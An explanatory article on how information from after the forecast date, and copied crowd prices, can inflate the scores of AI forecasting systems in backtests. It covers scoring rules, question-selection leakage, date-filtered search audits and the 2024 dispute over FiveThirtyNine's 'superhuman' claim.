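# Leakage of crowd prices and later news into tests of AI forecasting ability

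## How AI forecasters are tested and where information can leak in

An AI forecaster gives probabilities for future events, such as an election result or the level of an interest rate at the end of a month. Its main part is a language model, the kind of AI program behind chatbots, which developers train on a very large body of text. Many AI forecasters can also search the web. Researchers test them by comparing their probabilities with what happened.

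Information can leak into such a test in two ways. The forecaster may have information from after the date it is supposed to be forecasting from, which lets it look up or remember the answer instead of predicting it. It may also repeat a probability that a betting market or a group of human forecasters has already published. Either can make a system look better at forecasting than it is.

### From a question to a score

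A forecasting question needs a date and rules exact enough that people can later agree on the answer. For example, Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from people and AI systems, asked in an early 2026 tournament whether OpenAI would file an initial registration statement for an IPO with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before March 15, 2026. Rules and fine print set out what counts as a yes. The platform later resolves the question, meaning it officially settles it as yes or no.

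Metaculus compares models by giving each the same prompt, which contains the question, some background, the resolution rules, a long summary of recent news and the current date. The model writes how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and one short scenario for each answer, then gives a probability between 0 and 100%. Other developers build larger systems around the model. According to its maker, GreeneiBot2, which won the tournament, runs several search and research services in parallel and combines the forecasts from repeated runs.

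*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines forecasting as estimating P(Z = 1 | I_t), where Z is 1 if the question resolves yes and 0 if it resolves no, and I_t is the information available strictly before the forecast time t. The forecast must be made before the resolution date, and it is admissible only if it uses only information in I_t.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast f and the outcome o, where o is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

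Brier score = (f − o)²

A forecast of 0.7 on a question that resolves yes gets a Brier score of (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the question resolves no, the same forecast scores 0.49. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to everything gives 0.25. Researchers average the score over many questions because a single result depends heavily on luck. The Brier score also gives forecasters a reason to state what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 0.7, and 0.30 by claiming to be certain it will happen.

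Squared probabilities are hard to read. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, therefore propose a rescaled version:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

For the forecast above, √0.09 is 0.3, so the index is 70. Perfect foresight gives 100, always answering 50% gives 50, and complete certainty in the wrong answer every time gives 0. A forecaster who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that does not picks the right side every time but gets an index of 51, so the index is not the percentage of correct answers.

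Researchers also have to average the Brier scores before converting them to the index. If they computed an index for each question and averaged those, they would reward exaggeration. The person with the 70% belief could expect 58 points for reporting it and 70 points for claiming certainty. Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the index keeps the Brier score's incentive for honesty, but they withdrew the claim in March 2026 after readers objected. With hundreds of questions and a single conversion at the end, the distortion is very small.

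### What to compare a score with

A Brier score of 0.09 may be excellent or poor, depending on the questions. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that if events of some kind happen with frequency b, a person who always answers b, with no insight into any particular case, gets an expected score of b(1 − b). That score is 0.25 for events that happen half the time and 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time.

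The mix of questions also affects which forecaster scores better. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions of each kind. A forecaster who is perfect on the rare events but has no skill on the coin tosses averages 0.125. One who has no skill on the rare events but scores 0.15 on the coin tosses averages about 0.1, which is the better score.

Researchers compare an AI forecaster with other forecasters who answered the same questions. In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) compared models with the general public and with expert forecasters on 200 questions. The most demanding human standard in common use is the superforecaster, a person with an unusually accurate record in earlier forecasting tournaments. Superforecasters' predictions go out of date, however. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*,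 from July 2026, relied on superforecaster predictions from 2024, so the institute had to cover the time since then with a statistical extrapolation that it says grows less reliable over time.

A third standard is the crowd price, which is the probability implied by a prediction market's price or by the combined forecast on a platform such as Metaculus. It is publicly available for every question that people trade or forecast on, and it changes as news comes in. If the crowd price for the worked example was 0.8, the crowd scored 0.04, which is better than the forecaster's 0.09.

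On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. At a price of 60 cents, a trader who thinks the event has a 70% chance of happening expects to gain 10 cents on each contract they buy, while a trader who puts the chance at 50% has a reason to sell. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down until the two sides balance.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, worked out when the balancing price equals the traders' average belief. Their first model assumes logarithmic utility, which means that an extra dollar matters less to richer traders. A trader with wealth y and belief q then wants to hold y(q − π)/(π(1 − π)) contracts at price π, where a negative number means selling. If wealth is unrelated to belief, these amounts add up to zero exactly when π is the mean belief. If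 richer traders hold different beliefs from poorer ones, the richer traders' beliefs affect the balancing price more.

The economist Charles Manski questioned what justifies reading a price as a probability. In his model, traders care only about expected profit and stake everything they have. A price of $0.33 then means that about 67% of traders think the event is less than 33% likely, but their average belief need not be near 33%. In response, Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that under more ordinary attitudes to risk, the price stays close to the average belief. The two are generally very close between $0.20 and $0.80 and differ most near $0 and $1. A crowd price is therefore a reasonable summary of what traders think, though it is less accurate for events that look almost certain or almost impossible.

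Metaculus works without trading. For yes-or-no questions it takes the median of its users' forecasts and gives recent ones more weight.

### Backtests and live tests

In a live test, researchers collect forecasts before the outcomes are known and score them after the questions resolve. They only have to assume that nobody could have looked up the answer on the day of the forecast and that the record of the forecast is genuine. Live tests are slow, though. A new system gets a preliminary ranking on ForecastBench after about ten days and a place on the main leaderboard after 50 days, and forecasts about next year can't be scored until then.

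Waiting also limits the number of questions, which makes the results noisy. In the tournament of early 2026, Metaculus could compare its ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on only 99 questions. The bots scored 1.25 points per question lower than the professionals on the platform's own scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 points lower to 2.37 points higher. The gap narrowed the next season, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) again found no statistically significant difference between the two teams.

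A backtest avoids the wait for questions to resolve by using ones that already have. The developer picks an earlier as-of date and asks the forecaster to answer with only what people knew on that date. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Hindcast*, describe this as grading the probability that the system would have assigned before anyone knew the outcome. This assumes that no later information reaches the model by any route, and that the questions resemble those someone could sensibly have asked at the time. Even if both assumptions hold, good results on the past may not carry over to the future. *FinForesight* (2026), a benchmark for financial forecasting, treats this as an open question for its own field.

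Developers still backtest because improving a forecaster means trying many changes to its prompts, search tools and training. Each round of live testing takes days or weeks, as *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) notes, while a backtest gives a score as soon as the model finishes answering. Backtests also offer more questions. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes a workflow that generates questions for a given forecast date, so developers can refresh the test as newer models appear.

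Backtests have a mixed record of predicting live performance. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of eleven Metaculus analyses, lists systems that did well in backtests and later did well live. Developers trained one of these, Foresight-32B, on past questions, and it later reached first place in a live sports ranking. The synthesis also argues against trusting backtested claims that AI had matched superforecasters, because nobody had reliably reproduced those results in large live tests by May 2026.

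Some developers now use very short live tests. Metaculus runs MiniBench, a series of two-week rounds with about 60 automatically generated questions each. These tests give fast feedback without the risk that later news will leak in, but they only cover events that settle within days.

### Four routes on one timeline

The table below gives a timeline of a backtest, with invented dates. The forecasting question is whether a central bank will cut its interest rate by March 31, 2026.

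| Date | What happens | Route by which information can enter |
|---|---|---|
| January 10, 2026 | The question opens and people begin to forecast on it | Visible prices: the forecaster may see what the crowd thinks |
| February 1, 2026 | As-of date: the forecaster may use only what people knew by this day | |
| March 31, 2026 | Resolution: the bank has not cut, and the question resolves no | Search: news reports and updated web pages now contain the answer |
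| June 30, 2026 | Training cutoff: the model's training text ends here | Training data: the model has learned from five months of text written after the as-of date |
| October 1, 2026 | The developer selects questions that have resolved | Question choice: the selection itself can hint at the answers |
| October 2, 2026 | The forecaster answers as if it were February 1, and evaluation follows at once | |

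Question choice is the least obvious of these routes. The developer who picks questions in October already knows how they ended. For example, a question with a 2030 deadline can be in the set only if something settled it early, so a model can often infer the answer from its inclusion.

Search can leak later information because the forecaster is searching the web as it is in October 2026. Developers can limit results to pages dated before February 1, but pages change after publication and their dates are often wrong.

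Training data can leak later information when the training cutoff falls after the as-of date. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, call a question leakage-eligible if it resolves after the as-of date and no later than the cutoff. The central-bank question is eligible because it resolved three months before the model's training text ended. The text can leak the answer without containing the question or stating the answer directly. For example, an article from May about stubbornly high mortgage rates would push the model toward the right answer.

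A developer can prevent this leak by using only questions that resolved after the model's training cutoff, though there may be few of them for a new model. Paleka and colleagues observe that companies have been releasing models closer and closer to their cutoff dates, which leaves little time for questions to resolve in between. They also recommend adding a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff, because stated cutoffs are unreliable.

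Crowd prices can reach the forecaster in the prompt, through search or in the training text. A price from February 1 or earlier was public on the as-of date, so strictly speaking it is not leakage. A price from March 20 is leakage, because by then traders had reacted to almost seven more weeks of news.

Suppose that researchers had instead run the same question as a live test. They would have chosen it before anyone knew the outcome and collected the forecast on February 1 from a model that already existed. The model's search results and training data could not have included any report from March, but the crowd price would have been just as visible.

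### Why later news and copied prices are different faults

In the central-bank example, the crowd price on February 1 is 0.30. One AI forecaster finds a news report from April, answers 0.01 and gets a Brier score of 0.0001. It could not have given that answer on February 1, before the report existed, so it did not make a forecast. Someone who trusted the score and used the system for a decision about next year's interest rates would find it far less accurate than they expected.

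A second forecaster reads the crowd price, submits 0.30 and scores 0.09. This was a real forecast, and anyone who used it on February 1 would have got the accuracy that the score measures. But the skill came from the crowd, and a few lines of code that copied the price from a website would have done equally well, so the score gives no evidence about the model's own judgment.

The two faults need different remedies. A properly run live test keeps out later news, but the AI can still copy the crowd's forecasts. Hiding those forecasts prevents copying, and Metaculus hid its professionals' forecasts during the 2026 tournament. However, a backtest with hidden prices can still leak the outcome.

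Paleka and colleagues suggest dealing with prices another way, by letting the model see them and measuring how much it improves on the crowd. They point out that human forecasters can usually see the crowd's view too and have an incentive to beat it. Ye and colleagues likewise score each forecast against both the outcome and the market's price on the as-of date.

How much it matters if a system copies the market price depends on what the test is for. A company that only wants accurate probabilities has no reason to hide the price from its system, but a researcher who wants to know how well AI would forecast questions that no market covers has to test the system without market prices.

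## Answers given away by the choice of questions

A model with no search access and no knowledge of anything after the as-of date can still sometimes deduce the answers in a backtest from how the developer chose the questions. Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage.

### Keeping only questions that have resolved

Suppose that in 2026 a developer downloads every resolved question from a forecasting platform, and one of them asks whether a certain country will have a civil war before 2036. The platform can't resolve this question as no until the end of 2035, so the war must have happened.

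Bayes' rule gives the probability that a forecaster should assign after seeing that a question is in the set:

P(yes | in set) = P(in set | yes) × P(yes) / [P(in set | yes) × P(yes) + P(in set | no) × P(no)]

Suppose the honest forecast was 30%, and a third of that probability was for a war starting before the developer collected the questions. Then P(in set | yes) is 1/3 and P(in set | no) is 0, so P(yes | in set) is (0.3 × 1/3)/(0.1 + 0) = 1. With the same conditional probabilities, any honest forecast above zero would also give 1.

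The deduction can also give the answer no. Paleka and colleagues imagine someone asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a test set compiled in 2025 can include the question as resolved only if she had died. Suppose a forecaster in 2021 gave a 40% chance that she would reach 100, 45% that she would die before the set was compiled, and 15% that she would die between then and her birthday. Given that the question is in the set, the probability of yes is 0/0.45 = 0. The honest forecast of 40% gets a Brier score of 0.16, while the deduced forecast of 0% gets a perfect 0.

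This kind of selection also makes honest forecasters look worse than they are. Someone who gives 10% to events that happen 10% of the time can expect a Brier score of 0.09. If the developer keeps only the events that happened, the same forecasts score 0.81.

Early resolution is harmless if the deadline has also passed by the time the questions are collected. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question opened on April 17, 2023, about whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off before May 1. It lifted off on April 20. A developer collecting questions that June would have found this one resolved whether or not the rocket had lifted off, so its presence would not have revealed the answer.

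Halawi and colleagues knew that questions that resolve early usually resolve yes, and they guarded against one way of revealing early resolution. They tested their system at up to five simulated dates per question, spaced between the question's opening and closing dates. Spacing them between the opening and resolution dates would have given every question the same number of forecasts, but the simulated dates would then have depended on when the question resolved, which is a clue to the answer.

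A developer who sets an earliest resolution date can create a similar problem. Suppose the as-of date is January 1 and the question is whether an event will happen by the end of June. The event has a 20% chance of first happening between January and April and a 20% chance of first happening in May or June, so the correct forecast is 40%. If the developer keeps only questions that resolved in May or later, the early yes cases are removed and the probability of yes falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 25%. Moving the as-of date to May 1 removes the problem, because a forecaster on that date would know that the question was still open.

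### How common the flaw is

In the same paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Paleka and colleagues audited four published question sets. One was the set of 914 questions from five platforms on which Halawi and colleagues had tested their system. At least 3.8% of these questions, or about 35, concerned events that resolved early and needed no forecasting. Paleka and colleagues cite "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" as one that the developers should have filtered out.

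The share was at least 10% in the benchmark from *PROPHET* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which combines Metaculus questions that resolved in August 2024 with older questions from the prediction market Manifold. Paleka and colleagues present both figures as lower bounds but do not explain how they counted, so it is unclear how they treated borderline cases.

PROPHET selects questions in a second way that depends on the outcome. Tao and colleagues wanted questions that a forecaster could reasonably answer from the news, so they used a language model to estimate how much each article raised the probability of the answer that turned out to be correct. They kept a question in the main set only if at least one article raised that probability a lot. This tends to remove surprises, so a forecaster who knows about the filter has a reason to trust the news more than usual. The effect is probably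 small, since a later version of the benchmark has 612 questions in the main set and only 43 outside it.

To deduce an answer, a model has to suspect that it is in a backtest and have some idea of the real date. Halawi and colleagues' basic prompts gave the question's opening date as today's date, so they hinted at neither. But the team trained their model on forecasts that had beaten the crowd, using questions that resolved before June 2023. If one of these questions asked whether something would happen by 2030, it had almost certainly happened, and the forecasts that beat the crowd were the higher ones. A model could learn from this to raise its probability whenever a deadline is far away, which would make its forecasts worse in real use. Nobody has measured whether this happened.

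### Questions written from news reports

Some developers write their questions after the event. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, built the Daily Oracle benchmark from six news articles a day. A language model summarises the new events in each article, then writes two true-or-false questions and two multiple-choice questions that someone could have asked before publication. The developers instruct it to make the answer to one true-or-false question yes and the other no. The model also invents three wrong options for each multiple-choice question. Articles from 2020 to 2024 produced 31,510 questions.

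News reports are mostly about things that happened, and they contain details that nobody would have thought to ask about beforehand. Daily Oracle, for example, includes a question about whether a body will be found inside a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. A forecaster who took this question at face value would answer close to 0%, but one who knew that the questions came from news articles would suspect that the answer was yes, because the question was so specific.

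Bayes' rule applies here too, with less extreme numbers. Suppose such a discovery had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, and the developer's system had a 1 in 100 chance of writing this question if the discovery happened and a 1 in 10 million chance if it did not. A forecaster who sees the question should then put the probability of the discovery at about 91%. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of Daily Oracle's questions are too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, though they call this judgment subjective.

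Multiple-choice questions can give away part of the answer in their wording. One asks where the second known human case of bird flu in the United States will be reported by March 2024, so the forecaster learns that there was a second case. Another asks how many US states the path of a total solar eclipse will cross, a number astronomers can calculate years ahead.

Dai and colleagues screened their questions. A language model gave each one 0, 1 or 2 points on seven criteria, including whether it leaked information and whether anyone could have answered it before publication, and they kept those with at least 13 points out of 14. On a sample of 60 questions, the model's decisions to keep or reject matched the consensus of four human reviewers 85% of the time. But screening questions one at a time cannot detect that the whole set leans towards events that occurred. Dai and colleagues acknowledge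 this bias.

Questions can also be missing because their subjects have disappeared. Paleka and colleagues describe a company that shuts down in early 2025. In 2024, someone could sensibly have asked about its revenue in the third quarter of 2025, and the correct answer would have been $0. After the closure, journalists write less about the company, so a system that generates questions from news articles is unlikely to produce this one. Researchers who study investment funds call this survivorship bias. If 5 out of 100 companies fail and 57 of the rest grow, the right probability of growth for a randomly chosen company is 57%, but a forecast of 60% scores best on a test that includes only the survivors. Forecasters also lose no points on such a test for failing to foresee a collapse.

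### What a weak classifier can guess

Paleka and colleagues measured how well the answers can be predicted from the questions alone. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model released in 2021, on earlier questions and their answers, then tested it on later ones, giving it no search results. The model was too old to have seen the test questions in its original training. They balanced the yes-or-no questions so that always giving the same answer would be right half the time.

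| Questions | Accuracy from guessing | DeBERTa's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Daily Oracle, four options | 25% | up to 80% |
| Four-option questions from a rebuilt version of the Daily Oracle process | 25% | 55% |
| Metaculus | 50% | 55% |
| Manifold | 50% | 59% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix, which gives no separate figure for Daily Oracle's true-or-false questions. The main text reports accuracies over 80% on those questions.

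Paleka and colleagues used a newer question-writing model and improved prompts for the rebuilt version. This removed much of the problem, but the classifier was still right more than twice as often as chance. One likely reason is that a language model wrote the wrong options, which Dai and colleagues themselves suggest may be less plausible than the true answer.

The results on Metaculus and Manifold are harder to interpret. Paleka and colleagues believe the classifier only picks up shortcuts, but it could also have learned that certain kinds of events rarely happen, which would be just as useful in a live test. A score slightly above chance is therefore weak evidence of leakage.

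### Remedies and what they leave unsolved

Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the evaluation. This rule excludes both the civil war question and the one about Queen Elizabeth. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper with the same lead author, applied a version of the rule. It used questions from Metaculus and Manifold that were scheduled from the start to resolve between May 1 and August 15, 2024, and did resolve in that period. Over 500 questions qualified, and 242 of those passed a further check for clarity and relevance.

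With only 242 questions, the results are noisy. If individual Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, their average has a standard error of about 0.013, which is large enough to hide real differences between good forecasters. The rule also limits the test to questions with short deadlines, so the test can't measure how well a system forecasts ten years ahead.

Developers often remove questions that attracted few forecasters, which can bring the problem back. On Manifold, more than half of the questions that resolved in each month of late 2024 had fewer than 12 forecasters. Paleka and colleagues note that this filter removes many reasonable questions that resolved quickly. A question about whether something will happen by a deadline has usually resolved yes if it resolved quickly, so the filter can tilt the remaining set towards no.

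For questions written from news, developers can add variants with the opposite outcome. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues had a language model change key details in each question while keeping its theme. For example, a report about schools closing in Nevada could also produce a question about schools in Washington. They then found out what had happened using an AI search service, which had an error rate below 5%, and ended up with 2,621 questions. Their instructions also told the question-writing model to leave out any hint that it was working from a later article.

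Variants correct the imbalance between yes and no answers, but the questions remain oddly specific. A forecaster may still be able to distinguish details of real events from details that a model made up. Variants also don't restore questions about companies that dropped out of the news.

Writing the questions before the event keeps hindsight out of the wording, but selecting among them later can still leak answers. This happened with Halawi and colleagues' questions, which were all written in advance. The developer therefore also has to fix the full list beforehand and account for every question on it, including those still open.

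Some questions written in advance are later annulled because of ambiguity or other problems. At Metaculus this happens to roughly 8% of questions, according to FutureSearch, which builds AI research agents. If unexpected events are more likely to make a question ambiguous, leaving out the annulled ones makes the test a little too easy. FutureSearch has automated writing and resolving questions, and produced 1,499 for October to December 2025. Automation makes lost questions easier to replace but doesn't remove this bias.

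### Whether the flaws change rankings

If every forecaster benefited equally, leakage would improve all the scores and leave the ranking unchanged. Paleka and colleagues accept that this may be true of some flaws, and say they have no proof that earlier claims about AI forecasters were inflated. They worry that some systems may benefit from the flaws more than others, even if nobody intended it.

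Comparisons with human crowds are especially vulnerable to this leak, because the crowd made its forecasts before anyone selected the questions. In Halawi and colleagues' test, the system had a Brier score of 0.179 and the crowd 0.149. Suppose the crowd had given 30% to each of the 3.8% of questions that resolved early, all as yes, and an AI system had deduced the answers. The crowd would have scored 0.49 on those questions and the system 0. Over the whole test, that would have improved the system's score relative to the crowd's by 0.038 × 0.49, or about 0.019, which is more than half of the gap. There is no evidence that Halawi and colleagues' system did this, but a leak of this size could change which forecaster scores better when the scores are close.

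Rankings of AI systems can also change if some developers train on similar questions and others do not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model that Dai and colleagues tested, answered 64% of the true-or-false questions and 62% of the multiple-choice questions from 2024 correctly without search. DeBERTa, a far weaker model, reached about 80% after training on questions from the same source. The test periods may not match exactly, but the difference suggests that general-purpose models were missing most of the shortcuts. A developer who trained a system on Daily Oracle could outscore those models without making the system any better at forecasting.

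## Later news reached through web search

Developers who backtest an AI forecaster often let it search the live web and rely on the search engine's date filter to hide everything after the as-of date. On Google, for example, adding "before:2021-11-11" to a query should return only pages from before that day. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that for most questions these filters let through at least one page with important later information, and often one that revealed the answer.

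### How later facts get past a date filter

The forecaster writes a query. The search engine ranks the pages in its current index and leaves out those with a recorded date after the limit. The developer's software then downloads the current versions of the remaining pages, and the language model reads them. The filter checks only the recorded date, and no step restores the text a page had on the as-of date.

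Many pages change while keeping their original date. One question in the audit, opened on November 11, 2021, asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024. The filtered search returned a missile-launch database first published in 2017, but its publisher had kept adding launches through 2023.

Some web pages update automatically. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) used a search service to look up shares in the fashion company Tapestry, with a date limit of July 21, 2024. The service returned the price from July 23, 2025, taken from a live display on a financial website.

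Later news can also appear on the same page as an old article. For the missile question, the search returned a 2016 article whose main text didn't mention later events, but the page's list of related articles included one about a North Korean launch in December 2023.

The date shown on a page can be wrong, so checking it does not reliably exclude later news. One question, dated November 18, 2021, was whether another state would join NATO before 2024. A page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023.

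A page can reveal the answer by leaving something out. For a question from October 2021 about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search returned a CNN timeline of conflict between the two countries from 1951 to 2025. The timeline listed no such war, so a model could infer that none had happened. Software that looks for statements about the outcome would find nothing to remove. The date filter let the page through even though its web address contained the year 2025.

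### How often the filters failed

El Lahib and colleagues collected 393 resolved Metaculus questions and used each question's opening date as the search cutoff. A language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries per question, and the team downloaded 38,879 pages from Google, about 100 per question. They repeated the process on DuckDuckGo, which gave usable results for 389 questions and a total of 34,454 pages.

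An AI judge then scored every page from 0 to 4. A page scored 0 if it had no later information or only something irrelevant, such as a 2024 copyright notice. The table shows the share of questions with at least one page that reached each score from 1 to 4.

| Score | What the page reveals | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | Later information on the topic that does not help | 98.5% | 98.2% |
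| 2 or more | A weak hint about the answer | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| 3 or more | Strong evidence, or the answer to part of the question | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | The answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

A question counts as leaking if even one of its about 100 pages contains a leak. A forecaster that reads only ten pages per question would therefore find the answer less often than these figures suggest, unless the leaking pages rank near the top.

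The judge was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI language model that anyone can download. It was given the correct answer when it scored each page. To check its scores, two people scored 134 pages and settled their disagreements by discussion. The judge's score matched theirs on 76.1% of the pages, counting 0 and 1 as the same because pages with either score don't help a forecaster. Most of the other scores differed by one point. Agreement was 0.85 on a measure that penalises large differences more heavily and gives 1 for a perfect match.

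The judge gave 23 of the 134 pages a score of 4, meaning that the page revealed the answer. The human reviewers agreed on 18 of these and gave the other five a 3, meaning that the page contained strong evidence.

The figures for major leakage are less certain, because even a small error rate per page adds up over 100 pages. If the judge mistakenly gave a 3 to one harmless page in 500, about 18% of questions with no real leaks would still count as having major leakage. In the human check, the judge made this kind of mistake on one of the 68 pages that the reviewers scored 0 or 1. This sample is too small to estimate the error rate well, but the mistake suggests that the 71% and 81% figures may be somewhat too high.

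Leakage was more common for older questions. For questions opened in 2021 and 2022, between 46% and 48% of the pages contained some later information. For 2023 the share was 34.5% on Google and 31.4% on DuckDuckGo, and for 2025 it was 26.6% and 27.7%. The set had no questions from 2024. El Lahib and colleagues point out that older pages have had more time to collect updates. A developer who adds old questions to make a test larger therefore also raises the share of pages that leak.

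### What the leaking pages did to forecasts

El Lahib and colleagues next gave gpt-oss-120b different groups of the Google pages and asked it to forecast the answers to 93 yes-or-no questions. The questions all opened in 2025, after the model's training cutoff, and each had at least one page that revealed the answer.

| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Mean Brier score | Median Brier score |
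|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| No later information (score 0) | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
| Weak hints to full answers (2–4) | 9.6 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
| Strong evidence to full answers (3–4) | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| Full answers only (4) | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

With clean pages, the model did barely better than always answering 50%. Fewer than five strongly leaking pages cut its average score (lower is better) by more than half. The median score of 0.014 means at least half of its forecasts were within about 12 percentage points of the correct answer.

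Even with the answer available, the model sometimes got a question badly wrong, which is why the mean is so much higher than the median. El Lahib and colleagues suggest that the model can misread a single page and that more evidence helps prevent this. The prompt may also have confused the model by stating that the conditions for a yes had not yet been met.

The team measured the fall from 0.242 to 0.108 only on questions chosen because a page revealed the answer, which was true of just 41% of questions on Google. The fall therefore does not show how much leakage improves a typical backtest. The team also separated the leaking pages from the rest, while a forecaster in an ordinary backtest would have to notice two or three of them among many others.

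The same model judged the pages for leaks and made the forecasts. If it misunderstood a page, it could make the same mistake in both tasks, so the pages it classed as leaking may have influenced its forecasts more than they would influence another model's.

### Search rankings shaped by later events

A page with its original text and a correct date can still leak information through its place in the search results. When a developer searches Google for pages from 2022, Google ranks them with its current system, which can draw on later events.

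Search results can hint at an outcome even when every article in them is genuine, as the writer Gwern Branwen argued in the comments on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a 2024 post on the web forum LessWrong. Suppose that analysts wrote 50 articles predicting an Israeli attack on Iran and 50 predicting none. If Israel then attacked, people would read and link to the first group more, and some of the second group might disappear from the web. A later search might return eight correct predictions and two wrong ones in the top ten, which would push a forecaster towards the right answer.

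Paleka and colleagues looked for signs of this in real searches. When they searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020, one of the top results explained how the US Electoral College works, which they attribute to the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently showed results about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous during the COVID-19 pandemic. The top five results for "Yamal", limited to the first half of 2022, included a fan forum's discussion of the footballer Lamine Yamal, who was then 14.

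They also searched for "October 7" with results limited to before 2022 and got articles about conflict in the Middle East, although Hamas did not attack Israel on that date until 2023. A search for "June 18" returned mostly neutral results and nothing about the Battle of Waterloo, which took place on that day in 1815.

These examples are suggestive, but some have other explanations. Congress normally counts the electoral votes on January 6, and the Wuhan institute was a major laboratory before the pandemic. Nobody can rerun the search engine of 2018 to see what it would have returned. Paleka and colleagues did not measure the effect on forecasts. El Lahib and colleagues' audit would not detect this kind of leak, because their judge scored what each page contained, not why the search returned it.

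Paleka and colleagues suggest avoiding this leak by ranking pages with simple word matching, or with older models that have learned nothing about later events. They acknowledge that either could make the search much worse. A forecaster tested that way might score lower than it would in real use.

### Why deleting leaking pages can bias the test

Software can read each page and discard any that mention later events, but this also discards the information those pages contained on the as-of date.

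In the central-bank example, the honest forecast on February 1, 2026, depends on what people had written by then. Suppose a news site reported in late January that most economists expected a rate cut, then added a note in April that the bank had not cut. Someone who read the original article might have forecast 0.40 and got a Brier score of 0.16. If the filter deletes the article, the forecaster may stay at 0.30 and score 0.09. Paleka and colleagues warn that a test can overestimate a forecaster when the filter removes evidence that would have misled it.

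Deleting pages that contain later news can also make the test too hard. The missile database would have been useful in November 2021, when it listed only past launches. A filter that removes it because of entries added later leaves the forecaster with less information than was available at the time. This may be one reason the clean pages in El Lahib and colleagues' experiment helped so little.

The developer can't easily tell which effect is larger. Recovering the old version of each page would avoid both effects, which is one reason to search stored copies of the web instead.

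### The 2024 dispute over a "superhuman" forecaster

The weakness of date filters became widely known through an argument about FiveThirtyNine, a forecaster announced in September 2024 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o to search for articles, list reasons why an event might or might not happen, and give a probability.

*Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), the announcement of FiveThirtyNine, reported a backtest of the system on 177 Metaculus questions. FiveThirtyNine's accuracy was 87.7% (±1.4 points), compared with 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd. The team called this superhuman because crowds usually forecast better than individual people. They wrote that GPT-4o had no training data from after October 2023 and that the system could read only articles published before a certain date.

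The LessWrong user habryka tested the date restriction with one of the team's examples, whether Israel would attack Iran before May 1, 2024. He searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran" with a date limit of October 1, 2023. Google dated the first result to August 2022, but the article included updates from April 19, 2024. The publication date in the page's code was also in 2022, so checking it would not have revealed the later updates.

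He later found that the team's software also checked for a last-updated date, though he doubted such dates were reliable. According to Paleka and colleagues, the team had also added a filter to discard articles that obviously contained later information. So the system had more protection than the first critics thought, but nobody had shown that it was enough.

Danny Halawi, who led the work on the earlier forecasting system, objected to the training cutoff. He found that GPT-4o knew that Mike Johnson had become speaker of the US House of Representatives in late October 2023, which was the subject of a question in the Metaculus data. He then ran the FiveThirtyNine team's code on 324 questions that all opened after November 2023. FiveThirtyNine got a Brier score of 0.195, while the crowd got 0.141.

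Some readers wanted another researcher to check this replication before they trusted it. Because the two tests used different questions, it is more useful to compare the system with the crowd, and the system was clearly behind on the newer questions. This fits the suspicion that leakage had helped it in the original test. But the replication can't separate leakage through search from leakage through training data, and the new questions may have suited the system less well.

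The team had beaten the crowd only after applying a statistical correction to its system's probabilities. In *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, FutureSearch also asked whether the system would still have won if the crowd's forecasts had been corrected the same way. FutureSearch declared a conflict of interest because it sells AI forecasting, and a simple system that beat human crowds would have made much of its work obsolete.

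Another criticism, independent of the backtest, was that FiveThirtyNine gave inconsistent probabilities. When a user asked whether Iran would possess a nuclear weapon before 2030, 2040 and 2050, it gave 35%, 30% and 30%. If Iran had one before 2030, it would also have had one before 2040 and 2050, so the later probabilities can't be lower than the first.

A member of the Metaculus team invited the developers, or anyone else, to enter a bot in its live tournament and offered to pay for the use of the AI models. No search could have found the answers to the questions in that tournament.

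### How later developers audited their own searches

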